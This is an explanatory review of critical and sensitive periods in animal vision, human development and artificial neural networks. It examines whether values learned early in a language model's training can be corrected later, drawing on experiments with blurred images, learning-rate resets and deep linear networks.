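# Critical learning periods in neural networks and sensitive periods in human development: can values learned early be corrected later?

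## What a critical period is and how one is tested for

A critical period is an early stretch of development in which missing or wrong experience causes damage that later experience can repair only slightly or not at all. Biologists first applied the idea to embryos, and later to imprinting in ducklings, birdsong, vision and second languages. In the late 2010s, machine-learning researchers began to look for critical periods in artificial neural networks, the kind of program that underlies image classifiers and chatbots. The idea bears on values because children and language models both pick up priorities from the first material they learn from, and some of that material is bad. If there were a critical period for values, later attempts to correct bad ones would mostly fail. Nobody has shown that people have one. *Sensitive Periods for Cognitive Change*, a paper from the University of Hamburg,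 says it is unknown whether even a sensitive period, the weaker form of a critical period, exists for the emotional and social habits of mind that children are assumed to acquire early.

### The closed eye

The standard example of a critical period comes from cats. In the early 1960s the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel sewed one eye of young kittens shut. A closed lid lets light through but no shapes, much like a cataract. Kittens that spent their first three months this way were blind in that eye when it was opened. Wiesel's Nobel lecture, *The Postnatal Development of the Visual Cortex and the Influence of Environment* (1981), traced the blindness to the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process images. *Critical Periods in Vision Revisited*, a review by Mitchell and Maurer (2022), reports that 84 percent of the cells there respond to either eye in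 a normal cat. After early closure very few responded to the deprived eye, whereas three months of closure in an adult cat had no effect.

Closing both eyes harmed these cells less than closing one, so disuse alone could not explain the blindness. The more likely cause was competition, in which the open eye's connections took over cells that the two eyes would normally share.

Hubel and Wiesel called the window of susceptibility the critical period. Wiesel reported that in macaque monkeys younger than six weeks, closing one eye for a few days was enough to cause a change. Over the following months, a marked change required several weeks of closure, and in the second year any change required months. An adult monkey showed no obvious change after having one eye shut for a year and a half.

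Many writers use "critical period" and "sensitive period" interchangeably, but *Sensitive Periods in the Development of the Brain and Behavior* (Knudsen, 2004) distinguishes them. A sensitive period is any limited stretch of development in which experience has an unusually strong effect on the brain. A critical period is a sensitive period whose effects are irreversible, so that normal experience afterwards does not restore normal function. Imprinting has a critical period, because a duckling's preference for the parent it first followed does not change after the period ends. The period in which a barn owl learns its map of sound is only sensitive. A young owl with distorted vision or hearing learns to match sounds to the wrong places. Once its senses are normal, it can still learn the right map as an adult, but only in sufficiently rich surroundings, not in a bare cage. Experimenters who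 tested only caged owls would have classed the period as critical, so the label depends on how hard somebody tried to reverse the effect.

### Late rescue and sliding windows

Experimenters test for critical periods with two designs. In a late-rescue design, every subject begins life with a deficit (corrupted or missing input), and the experimenter varies the age at which it ends. In a sliding-window design, the deficit has a fixed length, and the experimenter varies the age at which it starts. Vision researchers have used both designs on kittens, and Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, applied both to image classifiers by blurring the training images.

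Late rescue is a weak test for a critical period when every subject's deficit starts at birth, because the age at which the deficit ends then equals its length. An animal rescued at twelve months has also had twelve months of deprivation. Its poor outcome may mean that the critical period had ended, or that a longer deficit does more damage at any age, and data of this kind cannot separate the two explanations. If the outcome depends on age, values have to be corrected early, but if it depends on length of exposure, a late correction can work well after a brief bad influence.

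The sliding window removes this problem by holding *d* constant, so it shows well when a subject is vulnerable. But the apparent end of the period depends on how long a deficit the experimenter chose, since older animals need longer closure before anything changes. Hubel and Wiesel put the end in cats at about three months of age, but Mitchell and Maurer point out that this date rested on one animal, examined long after its eye had reopened, when it could already have partly recovered. A later team closed one eye for three months in older cats. It found changes in cats that were eight to nine months old at the start and no significant changes in those that were twelve months old, which moved the estimated end of the period to about a year. That estimate is also based on few animals, about ten.

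Researchers also can't infer how long damage remains repairable from how long the brain remains vulnerable to it. In monkeys, experimenters have opened the deprived eye and closed the other to force the weaker eye into use. The shift in the cortex reversed completely when they did this at 5.5 weeks, by half at eight weeks, and not at all at nine and a half months, although closing an eye at that age can still do harm. The ability to recover thus seems to end before the vulnerability does, but this evidence comes from only four monkeys, and those treated later had mostly been deprived for longer as well. In people the order may be reversed. Visual deprivation can damage sharpness of sight up to the age of about ten, yet most of seven adults born with cataracts in both eyes improved after playing an action video game for 40 hours, though none reached normal vision.

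A decisive experiment would vary the start and length of the deficit separately and then give every subject the same time to recover, but nobody can do this with children. Among the children whom British families adopted from Romanian institutions in the early 1990s, the mean age on entering an institution was 0.34 months, according to *Severe psychosocial deprivation in early childhood is associated with increased DNA methylation*, so age at adoption and length of deprivation are nearly the same number. Researchers split this group at six months but describe the split differently. Nelson, Zeanah and Fox (2019), in *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development*, write of adoption before or after six months of age, while *Early childhood deprivation and the impact of negative life events* (2025) treats the same cut as a measure of duration. Nelson and colleagues also ran a trial in Bucharest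 that randomly assigned 136 institutionalised children to foster care or continued institutional care. Randomisation ruled out the possibility that families chose the healthier children, but the trial did not randomise age at placement, so comparisons between children fostered earlier and later still mix age with time spent in the institution.

Language researchers also have trouble separating the effects of current age, starting age and years of experience, because the first is the sum of the other two. Large samples and explicit models can help. Hartshorne, Tenenbaum and Pinker (2018), in *A critical period for second language acquisition*, used data from 669,498 English speakers and a computational model to separate the three, and estimated that the ability to learn grammar drops at 17.4 years. Chen and Hartshorne (2021), in *More evidence from over 1.1 million subjects*, again placed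 the drop in late adolescence. This method depends on the model's assumptions about the shape of a learning curve. Deer, Harrall and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitive periods and other timing hypotheses in developmental psychopathology*, set out statistical tests for studies that follow children over years. The tests compare the hypothesis of a sensitive period with two alternatives, that all earlier exposures count or that only the latest one does.

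Most of these studies examine the effects of missing experience, whereas a child with bad values has learned something. Gabard-Durnam and McLaughlin (2020), in *Sensitive periods in human development*, recommend substitution designs, in which one kind of content replaces another, partly because deprivation can delay the window under study. International adoption is a natural example, since the child stops hearing one language and starts hearing another. The brain keeps a trace of the first language even without further exposure.

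### How a network learns

An artificial neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers, its weights, which start out random. The training program feeds in a small batch of examples and computes the loss, a number that grows as the network's outputs depart from the desired ones. It then works out the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a short step the opposite way:

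new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets the size of each step, and most training runs lower it as they go on. Stochastic gradient descent repeats these steps over many random batches, and one full pass through the data is an epoch.

A network has no age apart from this history. It has no hormones or maturing cells, so anything special about early data must work through the weights those data produced or through the training procedure. The falling learning rate is an obvious possible cause. Late data arrive when the steps are small, so they would have less effect even if the network were still as changeable as at the start. Experimenters can check this with a run at a constant rate, as Achille and colleagues did. They can also run the decisive experiment that is impossible with children, by copying a network at any step and training the copies on different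 data with everything else equal.

A language model is a network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. Developers train one in stages. In pretraining, by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict tokens in a huge corpus of web pages, books and code. Much of the text appears only once or a few times, so researchers usually measure progress in tokens or steps instead of epochs. Midtraining continues this process for a shorter time on selected text. Post-training turns the model into an assistant through example conversations and reinforcement learning, which makes highly scored answers more likely. Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on a smaller, narrower dataset.

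Developers do much of their deliberate teaching of values in post-training, after the model has been trained on nearly all of its text, so late correction is ordinary practice. "Early" in a language model's training can mean either the first part of pretraining or all of pretraining, as opposed to post-training, and an experiment on one does not settle the question for the other.

### Measuring values

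Values are stable priorities that guide choice. Psychologists measure people's values by using questionnaires about how important honesty or loyalty is to them, and by watching how they behave, such as whether a child shares or an adult returns money. People describe themselves flatteringly, and their behavior varies with the situation, so the best evidence is questionnaire answers and behavior that agree over several years.

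To test a model's values, researchers write many dilemmas in which two goods conflict, such as honesty and kindness, and count how often the model picks each. They vary the wording and the order of the options because either can change the answer. Since a single reply shows little, they look for a consistent preference across hundreds of dilemmas, which may reflect a value. Even then, the model's choices on a questionnaire may not match its actions when it runs software or handles someone's email.

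### Four results called "permanent"

Researchers use "permanent" for four outcomes that have quite different implications for correction. In one, the new thing cannot be learned at all. Wiesel described a monkey whose right eye was shut from the age of one week to one year, after which the experimenters closed the left eye instead. Two and a half years later, nearly all the recorded cells still responded only to the left eye, which had been open first. If a value behaved like this, only prevention would help. This outcome is also the hardest of the four to establish, because some untried method might work, as richer surroundings did for the owls.

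In other cases, learning is slow but still possible. Kittens raised in darkness until four months old seem blind when they come out, yet their sight can eventually become as sharp as normal. They improve more slowly the longer they were kept in the dark. An experimenter who stopped testing after a few weeks would wrongly record a permanent loss. If values followed the same pattern, correcting them would take longer but would still be possible.

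A skill can also recover while the brain circuits behind it remain altered. One of Wiesel's monkeys had an eye kept shut for nine days in its first month and then lived for four years with both open. It slowly regained fairly good sight in that eye, but the other eye still dominated its cortex. Mitchell and Maurer caution that the animal had developed a squint, which may have limited the cortex's recovery. Knudsen notes that children who never develop stereoscopic vision because of an early squint can judge depth very well from other cues, and only a specific test reveals the deficit. He argues that behaviour tends to understate how much early experience persists in the brain's circuits. Values might likewise appear corrected on every ordinary test while the old priorities remain and affect behaviour in an unusual situation.

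Finally, something learned late can be lost again. Kittens forced to use the deprived eye recover sharpness in it, but often lose the gain later. Covering the good eye for 50 to 70 percent of each day, and leaving both eyes open for the rest, instead produced stable, normal sight in both. Knudsen expects that wherever late experience pushes a circuit away from its preferred state, keeping it there will take continued effort. Such a correction looks complete on the day it ends, so the informative test is a later one, after years of ordinary life for a person or after further training on unrelated data for a model.

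## Blurred images early in training and lasting damage in image classifiers

Achille and colleagues modelled their main experiment on childhood cataracts. They used a convolutional network, a kind of image classifier whose lower layers respond to edges and textures and whose higher layers combine these into objects. They trained it to sort the images in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. For the first *t*₀ epochs, they shrank every training image to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarged it again, which kept the broad shapes but destroyed the fine detail. They then trained the network on sharp images for 160 more epochs, the same number that a control network trained only on sharp images received.

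A short period of blur did little harm, but if it lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network ended up much less accurate than the control, with up to three times the error. Timing also mattered. In the sliding-window version, which applied 40 epochs of blur starting at different points, blur did the most damage when it began at around epoch 30, while the network was still improving fast. It had little or no effect once accuracy had levelled off. The curve looks much like one for kittens that had an eye closed for 10 to 12 days at different ages, but epochs can't be converted to days, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared.

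The effect appeared across several network designs and training methods. A ResNet-18, which has shortcut connections that carry the gradient more easily to the lowest layers, had an even sharper critical period, so a weak training signal in those layers is probably not the cause. A network without convolutions showed the effect on handwritten digits. Networks trained with Adam, a method that rescales each step according to recent gradients, also showed it. The effect was stronger in deeper networks. Weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, made the critical period longer and less sharp. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reports critical periods even in networks that only multiply and add.

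### Flipped images and shuffled labels

Some early deficits did no lasting damage. Achille and colleagues trained some networks on upside-down images and others on images with shuffled labels, so that every cat might be labeled a truck. The networks soon returned to roughly normal accuracy, no matter how late the experimenters corrected the deficit. An upside-down photograph has the same kinds of edges and textures as an upright one, and wrong labels do not change the images. The lower layers could therefore learn mostly what they would have learned from normal data, and only the higher layers had to change.

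Replacing the images with white noise also did lasting harm, but less than blurring them. A network trained on noise had to memorise which patch of noise went with which label and learned nothing about photographs, while one trained on blurred images learned, falsely, that pictures contain no fine detail. In these networks, misleading experience therefore did more harm than uninformative experience. Animals show a similar difference, since rearing them in darkness can lengthen the critical period and reduce the damage.

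Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the experiment with a ResNet-18 and many more kinds of image damage. Changes in brightness or colour saturation did no lasting harm. Coarse pixels and a frosted-glass effect, which disturb local structure, lowered accuracy by more than two percentage points. The pattern has exceptions. Of three corruptions that Pawlak compared at different strengths, random noise did the most harm at moderate strength and the least at high strength.

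Experiments on speech show a similar split between low and high layers, although the early training data were not degraded, only replaced later. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, trained speech recognisers on one language and then switched them abruptly to another, to imitate international adoption. The networks soon lost the first language and became about as accurate in the second as networks trained only on the second (93.6 against 93.7 percent). Yet a trace of the first language remained, almost entirely in the lowest four of the twelve layers that process sound. The networks also relearned that language in 14 percent fewer steps than networks that had never heard it took to learn it. They lost much of this advantage when the researchers replaced their lowest layers with those of a network without the same history. Plantinga and colleagues argue that low-level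 features become entrenched because everything above depends on them, whereas higher-level features are easy to revise.

None of these networks had values, so we can only infer whether bad values resemble blur or wrong labels. A model that reads text in praise of cruelty still learns what cruelty is, who suffers from it and how people talk about it. On this view, its features are sound but it has attached approval to the wrong things, much as the network trained on shuffled labels attached the wrong names to clear pictures. Bad values would then be easy to correct. But early data can also leave something out, which is closer to blur. A model whose early text never described the suffering of some group might not develop the features to represent it.

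Another weakness of the comparison with labels is that later learning may build on a value, whereas nothing else in the network depended on the labels, which sat at the very top. If Plantinga and colleagues are right about why features become entrenched, a value that much else depends on could be hard to change even if it is abstract.

### Fisher information

To find out what changes inside a network when a critical period ends, Achille and colleagues measured how strongly its output depends on its weights. Let *p*_w(*y*|*x*) be the probability that a network with weights *w* gives the label *y* to the image *x*. If the experimenter nudges the weights by a small amount δw, the predictions change by an amount roughly proportional to δw · Fδw, where F is the Fisher information matrix:

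F = E[ ∇_w log p_w(y|x) ∇_w log p_w(y|x)ᵀ ]

Here ∇_w is the gradient with respect to the weights, and E is the average over the training images and over labels drawn from the network's own predictions. Changing a weight with low Fisher information makes almost no difference to the output, while a weight with high Fisher information is one the network relies on. The matrix has a row and a column for every weight, which makes it far too large to compute, so the researchers used its trace, the sum of the entries on its diagonal:

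tr(F) = E[ ‖∇_w log p_w(y|x)‖² ]

They interpret this number as a measure of the overall strength of the network's connections, or of how much information its weights hold about the training data.

The Fisher information rose steeply in the early epochs, then fell once accuracy began to level off, even though accuracy was still improving slowly. Achille and colleagues interpret the rise as memorisation and the fall as the removal of redundant connections. The rise and fall closely matched changes in the network's sensitivity to a short spell of blur. They measured the Fisher information in networks trained without blur, so damage from blur cannot explain the match. The match is still a correlation between two curves that rise and then fall, and the formula relating them has three adjustable constants.

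Achille and colleagues also measured how much information each layer held. In networks trained without blur, the middle layers held most of it. Blur destroys the detail that these layers process, and the information shifted to the top layers. When the blur ended early, much of the information moved back. When the blur lasted until epoch 100, the distribution hardly changed afterwards. In networks where the blur was removed too late, the filters of the lowest layer stayed smooth, so they picked up only coarse patterns. Achille and colleagues call the ability to redistribute information in this way "information plasticity" and argue that a critical period ends when the network loses it. They picture training as passing through a narrow bottleneck into a wide valley, where a network that took the wrong route stays trapped.

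This describes well what happened to the layers, but it may not explain why. The learning rate was falling throughout training, and the smaller weight updates alone could have kept the information where it was.

### Restoring the learning rate

In the main experiment, the learning rate started at 0.05 and dropped by 3 percent every epoch, both during and after the blur. It had fallen to 16 percent of its starting value by epoch 60 and to about 5 percent by epoch 100. A network whose blur ended at epoch 100 therefore saw as many sharp images as the control, but learned from them at about a twentieth of the control's learning rate. Training it for longer would hardly have helped, because the rate kept falling.

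Pawlak tested this explanation by resetting the learning rate to its initial value when the sharp images arrived. That almost closed the gap between the blurred networks and the control. Higher restored rates gave better final accuracy. Restarting at 0.001 after 20 or 40 epochs of blurred images, which was below the rate the schedule had reached by then, widened the gap. Since raising the rate improved recovery and lowering it worsened recovery, the results are strong evidence that the learning rate causes much of the apparent permanence.

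The same remedy entirely removed a related problem known as warm-starting, in which a network trains on part of a dataset before it gets the rest. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained a ResNet-18 on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training images and then on all of them. It classified 51.7 percent of new images correctly, compared with 56.2 percent for a network trained on the full set from the start, even though every image in the first half was sharp and correctly labelled. Both networks fitted their training images perfectly, so the warm-started one could still learn the new material but generalised worse from it. *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2024) treats trainability and generalisability as two separate aspects of plasticity.

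Ash and Adams found that a few epochs on the smaller set were enough to do damage, and they regard the blur result as one case of a more general effect. Pawlak's comparison supports this view, because networks trained first on 1,000 clean images, 2 percent of the dataset, ended up worse than networks trained first on corrupted versions of the whole dataset. So some of the harm that seems to come from bad early content may come from training for a long time on any narrow set of examples.

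A higher learning rate may have a price. Ash and Adams tried many combinations of batch size and learning rate, from 0.001 to 0.1, and some of them left no gap. But the networks that did well took about as long to train as fresh ones, and their final weights bore little relation to the weights they had started from. In effect they had forgotten the first round of training, including whatever was useful in it. Ash and Adams also devised a gentler method, called shrink and perturb:

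new starting weight = λ × old weight + small random noise

With λ at 0.6, networks that received their data in instalments matched the accuracy of networks retrained from scratch each time new data arrived, and they trained much faster. Some of the early learning was therefore worth keeping, and correction did not require erasing all of it. The method is similar to the full resets that researchers use in reinforcement learning, but milder.

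### The experiment at a constant rate

Achille and colleagues anticipated the objection about the learning rate and repeated the blur experiment at a constant rate. They still found a critical period, though a longer one, and concluded that the falling rate could not explain it. But their constant rate was 0.001, one-fiftieth of the main experiment's starting rate, and the falling schedule does not reach 0.001 until about epoch 128. The result shows that early blur can do harm without any fall in the rate, but not that a network would fail to recover at a high learning rate.

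A constant setting does not guarantee steps of constant effect, either. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, explain why. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through, so that doubling all the weights in a layer leaves the output as it was. What counts in such a network is the size of a step relative to the size of the weights. For ordinary gradient descent this gives

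effective learning rate = learning rate / ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖ is the overall size of the weights. If the weights grow during training, the effective rate falls even though nobody has touched the setting.

The network in the blur experiment had normalisation layers, but it also used weight decay, which restrains weight growth, so it is unclear how far its effective learning rate fell. If growing weights were part of the cause, we would expect the short, sharp critical periods seen in networks without weight decay. Lyle and colleagues tested their idea on warm-starting by training networks on 10 or 50 percent of CIFAR-10 for 70 epochs, then on all of it for another 70. Raising the learning rate again closed the gap when they also stopped the weights from growing, but worked less well when they didn't.

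Berariu, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *A study on the plasticity of neural networks*, found a warm-starting gap with four training methods at constant learning rates. Making the learning rate ten times higher in the second stage removed much of the gap. They also tried replacing layers of the warm-started network with randomly initialized ones, and had to replace all but the lowest few to close the gap. Blur affects the low and middle layers instead, so the two kinds of damage may have different causes even though a higher learning rate helps with both.

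The constant-rate experiment therefore only partly answers the challenge. The evidence best fits the view that late correction depends on how far the weights have to move and how large the steps are. This would also explain the null results, in which networks trained on flipped images or shuffled labels recovered despite the same falling schedule. Small steps are presumably enough to change how a network uses its features but not to rebuild them. There may also be some true entrenchment, since a small gap remained in Pawlak's blurred networks after the full rate was restored, and the speech networks kept their trace even though Plantinga and colleagues had deliberately avoided lowering the rate late in training.

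### Learning faces from the eyes or the mouth

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *A critical period for developing face recognition*, ran a similar experiment on faces. They trained networks to identify 50 people from photographs in which only the eyes or only the mouth was sharp, then switched them to fully sharp faces at epoch 15 or 80. After the early switch, the networks reached 85.67 percent accuracy (eyes) and 84.66 percent (mouth), compared with 87.32 percent for a network that had always seen whole faces. By these figures the recovery was partial, although Wang and colleagues call it full in their discussion. The late switch brought no improvement.

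Here too, the networks were learning in much smaller steps by the time of the late switch. The training program halved the learning rate whenever progress stalled, and a switched network kept the original run's schedule, so by epoch 80 the rate had dropped from 0.01 to below 0.001. A network that switched late also had only 70 epochs left, compared with 135 for one that switched early. When the experimenters reset the rate to 0.01, the network first trained on mouths began to learn again, and it did better than at 0.005 or 0.001. In a map of which parts of the picture influenced its decision, the eyes still accounted for only 27 percent, compared with 34 percent for a network trained on whole faces from the start.

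Wang and colleagues also switched networks from one partial view to the other, which is closer to replacing a value than sharpening an image is. A network switched from eyes to mouths at epoch 15 came to rely mainly on the mouth, as if it had never learned to prefer the eyes. A network switched at epoch 80 still relied mainly on the eyes. The early preference was therefore easy to overwrite while the learning rate was high. Wang and colleagues did not report whether restoring that rate would have overturned the preference later.

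They also improved accuracy without changing the learning rate, by training the late-switched mouth network to imitate a network that had learned from whole faces. It copied both that network's answers and the parts of the image it attended to. Accuracy reached 80.76 percent, about the same as with the learning rate raised to 0.001. A more informative teacher can make up for some of the accuracy lost to a low learning rate, though this network still fell well short of normal.

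### What average accuracy can hide

In most of these experiments the deficit affected every image, but Pawlak also tried deficits that affected only one, two or five of the ten classes. Overall accuracy could stay high, while the network often mistook images from the untouched classes for members of the damaged ones. With five damaged classes, it confused the two groups in both directions but did not start confusing the untouched classes with each other. Pawlak concludes that such narrow deficits are harder to notice and that restoring the learning rate helps less. Pawlak shows charts of misclassified images but gives no accuracy figures for the remedy, so the size of the difference is unknown. The claim deserves a proper test because early training text is more likely to be bad about one group or topic than about everything.

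Early training on blurred images can also make a network worse at classifying clean images but better at classifying images damaged in other ways. In *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, Raj and Gandhi (2025) blurred the images for the first 40 of 200 epochs, reduced the blur in stages and kept mixing some blurred images into the later training. A ResNet-18's error rose from 5.24 to 6.92 percent on clean images but fell from 25.03 to 18.78 percent on images with other kinds of damage. Raj and Gandhi therefore call the critical-period hypothesis incomplete. However, their own comparison suggests that the early timing contributed little. Networks trained with a fifth of the images blurred throughout had an error of 18.02 percent on damaged images, compared with 17.58 percent for networks trained with the early blur.

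### Predictions for correcting values

If a loss of information plasticity fully explained the damage, a late correction would fail whenever it needed features that the early data had not produced, and more training of the same kind would not help. The learning-rate results suggest instead that a bad value would persist mainly because the correction came when the learning rate was low. A higher learning rate would shift the value, but could also erase useful things that the model had learned along with it.

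On either account, a value that works like a label should change even at a low learning rate. An experimenter could test this by giving copies of one model the same late correction at several learning rates. If the value changed at every rate, it would resemble the shuffled labels. If it changed only at high rates, it would resemble the blurred features, and the experimenter would have to check what else the model had lost. If it did not change even at high rates, that would be much better evidence of a critical period than anything in the image experiments.

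The average result of such a test could hide a bad value that survived correction on only one topic, so the experimenter would need to score topics separately. The speech experiments also suggest that a model could pass every test and still relearn its old value in less time than a model that never had it would take to learn it.

All these predictions come from networks trained repeatedly on the same data, often for a hundred epochs or more in the image experiments. A language model is trained on much of its text far fewer times, so it has less opportunity to overfit an early portion as the warm-started networks did. Bad text early in pretraining may therefore do less lasting harm than early blurred images do to an image classifier.

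## How features learned first crowd out later ones

A falling learning rate explains much of the lasting damage from early blur, but early experience can also have a lasting effect on a network that learns at a constant rate. Once one part of a network produces the right output, the error disappears, and so does the signal that would have trained the other parts. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, by Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, analyses this effect in networks simple enough to study with equations. Each layer of a linear network only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results, so a stack of layers can compute nothing that a single layer could not. But the stack learns differently, because the effect of changing one layer depends on the size of the weights in the others.

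### Two pathways, one output

The model has two pathways, A and B, which represent two eyes. Each is a chain of *D* linear layers, and the network adds their outputs. The experimenters impose a deficit by freezing B's weights for a while. B still contributes its output, so A has to learn only what it lacks.

The data contain several features, meaning patterns that link inputs to outputs, and with suitable starting weights the network learns each one independently. Take a single feature of strength *S*, and suppose that all the layers in a pathway have the same strength *u*. Passing through the pathway multiplies a signal by u^D, so the network's total is u_A^D + u_B^D. The loss is half the squared gap between target and total:

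loss = ½ (S − total)²

Strengthening one layer slightly raises the total in proportion to the product of the pathway's other layers, which is u^(D−1). Gradient descent changes the layer in proportion to that effect and to the remaining gap:

du/dt = u^(D−1) (S − total)

With two or more layers, a pathway learns faster as it gets stronger. The gap between *S* and the pathways' total is the same for both pathways, and either one can close it.

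The following example, calculated from the equation rather than taken from the paper, illustrates how much a short freeze can matter. Suppose *S* is 10 and both pathways start at *u* = 0.1. Without a deficit, they grow together and supply 5 each. If B is instead frozen until A reaches *u* = 1, A supplies only 1 of the 10 units when the freeze ends. Nine tenths of the feature remains to be learned, and both pathways are free to learn it.

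With two layers, du/u is the same for both pathways at every moment, so the ratio of their strengths stays at ten to one from when B unfreezes until the end. Each pathway's contribution is the square of its strength, so B ends up supplying about 1 percent of the output.

With three layers, du/u² is the same for both pathways, so the difference between 1/u_B and 1/u_A stays at 10 − 1 = 9. A finishes at about 2.15, the cube root of 10, and B at about 0.106, barely above its starting strength, so B supplies about 0.01 percent of the output. Part of the contrast arises because A takes almost four times as long to reach 1 with three layers. If B stays frozen only as long as in the two-layer case, it supplies about 0.4 percent of the output. With a single layer, both pathways grow at the same speed whatever their strength, and B still supplies about 45 percent.

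Freezing B after the total has reached 10 has no effect, because neither pathway would have changed after that point. The vulnerable period therefore ends because no error remains to change the weights, even though they are still as plastic as before.

Later data cannot undo the imbalance either, as long as the steps are small. Neither the preserved ratio nor the preserved difference depends on the target *S*, so the imbalance would remain if *S* rose to 20, or fell to 1 and rose again.

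### Early, middle and late freezes

The researchers solved the equation numerically for depths from 2 to 13. Freezing B for the first 15 epochs gave A more of the feature, and the effect grew with depth. Freezing B from epoch 100 to 115 made almost no difference.

They then trained a network with four layers in each pathway, at a constant learning rate of 0.01, on a small task with eight features of different strengths. The network learned the strong features before the weak ones. When pathway B was frozen for the first 150 epochs, pathway A learned all eight features. A 150-epoch freeze starting at epoch 400 affected only the four weakest features, which the network had not yet learned. The pathways shared the other four equally. A freeze starting at epoch 750 had almost no effect. In this model, each feature has its own critical period, which ends when the network has learned that feature.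 If values behaved this way, there would be no single age or training step after which they all became difficult to correct.

Networks with Tanh and ReLU nonlinearities gave similar results, except that in the ReLU network the middle freeze also slightly affected partly learned features. A pathway can also get a head start without a deficit. *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (2025) analyses when one pathway finishes learning before the other begins, and finds that the balance of the starting weights can determine whether this happens. A lopsided network is therefore not, by itself, evidence of bad early data.

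The model also reproduces the result of an animal experiment. In 1972 R. W. Guillery raised animals with one eye closed and destroyed a small patch of retina in the open eye. As Turkel (1974) describes, cells connected to the closed eye failed to develop in the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay station between the eyes and the cortex, except in the region that matched the destroyed patch, where they had no competition. In the simulation, the researchers froze B for 200 epochs and permanently removed one feature from A. B then learned only that feature. The simulation shows that competition is enough to produce this pattern, though Guillery measured cell growth and not what the animals could see.

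Silencing the stronger competitor can also help after the damage has occurred. *Correction of amblyopia in cats and mice after the critical period* describes three cats that had one eye closed for three weeks before experimenters silenced the other eye. Afterward, the relay cells of the deprived eye were about as large as those of the other eye and of normally reared cats. In the equation, silencing A would likewise restore the gap between target and total, so B could start to grow. Reopening the deprived pathway alone does much less, because the other pathway already supplies most of the output.

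### Large steps can restore the balance

The equation describes training in infinitely small steps, but Kim and Lee (2026) show in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* that larger steps can erase the imbalance. Their argument depends on sharpness, a measure of how strongly the loss curves upwards around a solution. Gradient descent can settle at a solution only if the learning rate is below 2 divided by the sharpness. Above that limit, each step overshoots and the output starts to oscillate.

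If one pathway carries the whole feature,

sharpness = D × S^(2 − 2/D)

Spreading the feature equally over *H* pathways multiplies the sharpness by H^(2/D − 1), which is less than 1 when there are more than two layers. In the three-layer example above, sharing reduces the sharpness from about 65 to about 51. Above a learning rate of about 0.031, the network cannot settle with A carrying the whole feature. It oscillates, which gradually shifts the feature towards B. The split should become equal at a learning rate of about 0.039, provided no early overshoot is large enough to reverse the sign of A's output. With two layers, sharing does not reduce the sharpness, so raising the learning rate would not spread the feature in this way.

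Kim and Lee created the imbalance with slightly unequal starting weights or pathways of different depths instead of a freeze, but the same equation describes what happens next. They saw the same rebalancing in a small Tanh network. Raising the learning rate, which restored most of the accuracy of the image classifiers trained on blurred images, might therefore also undo some crowding out. In the worked example, however, only a narrow range of learning rates is useful.

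### Filling in a table

In the two-pathway model, the network always ends up with the right output, so the model cannot explain lasting errors. To explain these, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto used matrix completion, the task of filling in a large table from a few known entries. For example, a film service might predict how customers would rate films they have not seen. The task is feasible only if a small number of patterns, such as a taste for comedies, generate most of the table. The number of independent patterns is the table's rank.

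A deep linear network represents its guess at the table as a product of matrices, one per layer. It trains on the known entries, and the experimenters score it on the whole table. When the weights start small, gradient descent tends to find a solution with few patterns. In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019) found that extra layers strengthen this tendency, which often makes the guesses more accurate.

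The critical-period experiment trained networks to predict the missing entries of a 100-by-100 table of rank 10, then switched them to a table of rank 5. The networks were given 2,000 of the 10,000 entries in each table. After the switch, training continued for 30,000 epochs at a constant learning rate. Three-layer networks that switched by epoch 10,000 found a solution with few patterns and predicted the missing entries well. Those that switched later had learned many patterns from the old table, kept too many of them, and predicted worse. They could adjust the old patterns to fit the entries they were given, but the adjusted patterns gave wrong answers elsewhere. Once the patterns fit the given entries, training did not push the networks toward a simpler solution.

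The harm depended on what the network had learned from the early data. Starting with a table of rank 2 or rank 5 caused no harm. The harm also depended on how much data the network saw in the later task. With 3,000 or 4,000 known entries, the early task no longer mattered, because the old patterns could not fit that many entries and the network had to replace them.

The paper also reports that deeper networks were harmed more, but it measures harm relative to a fresh network of the same depth. Fresh networks had an average squared error of 0.795 with one layer, 0.053 with two and 0.0001 with three, so the deepest network had the most accuracy to lose. The single-layer network showed no harm because it could not predict missing entries in the first place.

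*Implicit Bias and Loss of Plasticity in Matrix Completion* (Shin and Yun, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about depth. Shin and Yun trained networks on a few entries of a table and later added more entries from the same table. In a two-layer network, known entries not linked by any row or column train separate weights, so nothing favours a common pattern. The network can settle on too many patterns, and Shin and Yun prove for some cases that it then fails to find the simple solution even after the linking entries are added. With three or more layers, all entries train shared middle layers, and the network usually finds few patterns from the start.

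Differences in the early data may explain the disagreement. A network that first learns a rank-10 table needs many patterns, even if its depth strongly favours simplicity. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto also found that depth increased the harm when they only withheld entries, giving the network 1,000 at first and 1,500 later. But specifying a rank-5 table of that size takes 975 numbers, so 1,000 entries are barely enough to determine it. Depth may protect a network if its early data already point to the simple solution, and harm it otherwise.

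### Learning to combine two views

Crowding out can reduce accuracy in ordinary nonlinear networks too. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2022), in *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, cut CIFAR-10 images into left and right halves and fed each half to its own pathway of a ResNet-18, which combined them later. They blurred the right half early in training, then trained the network on two sharp halves for 180 more epochs. To see which half mattered to each unit near the output, they varied one half while holding the other fixed:

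score = (variance due to left − variance due to right) / (variance due to left + variance due to right)

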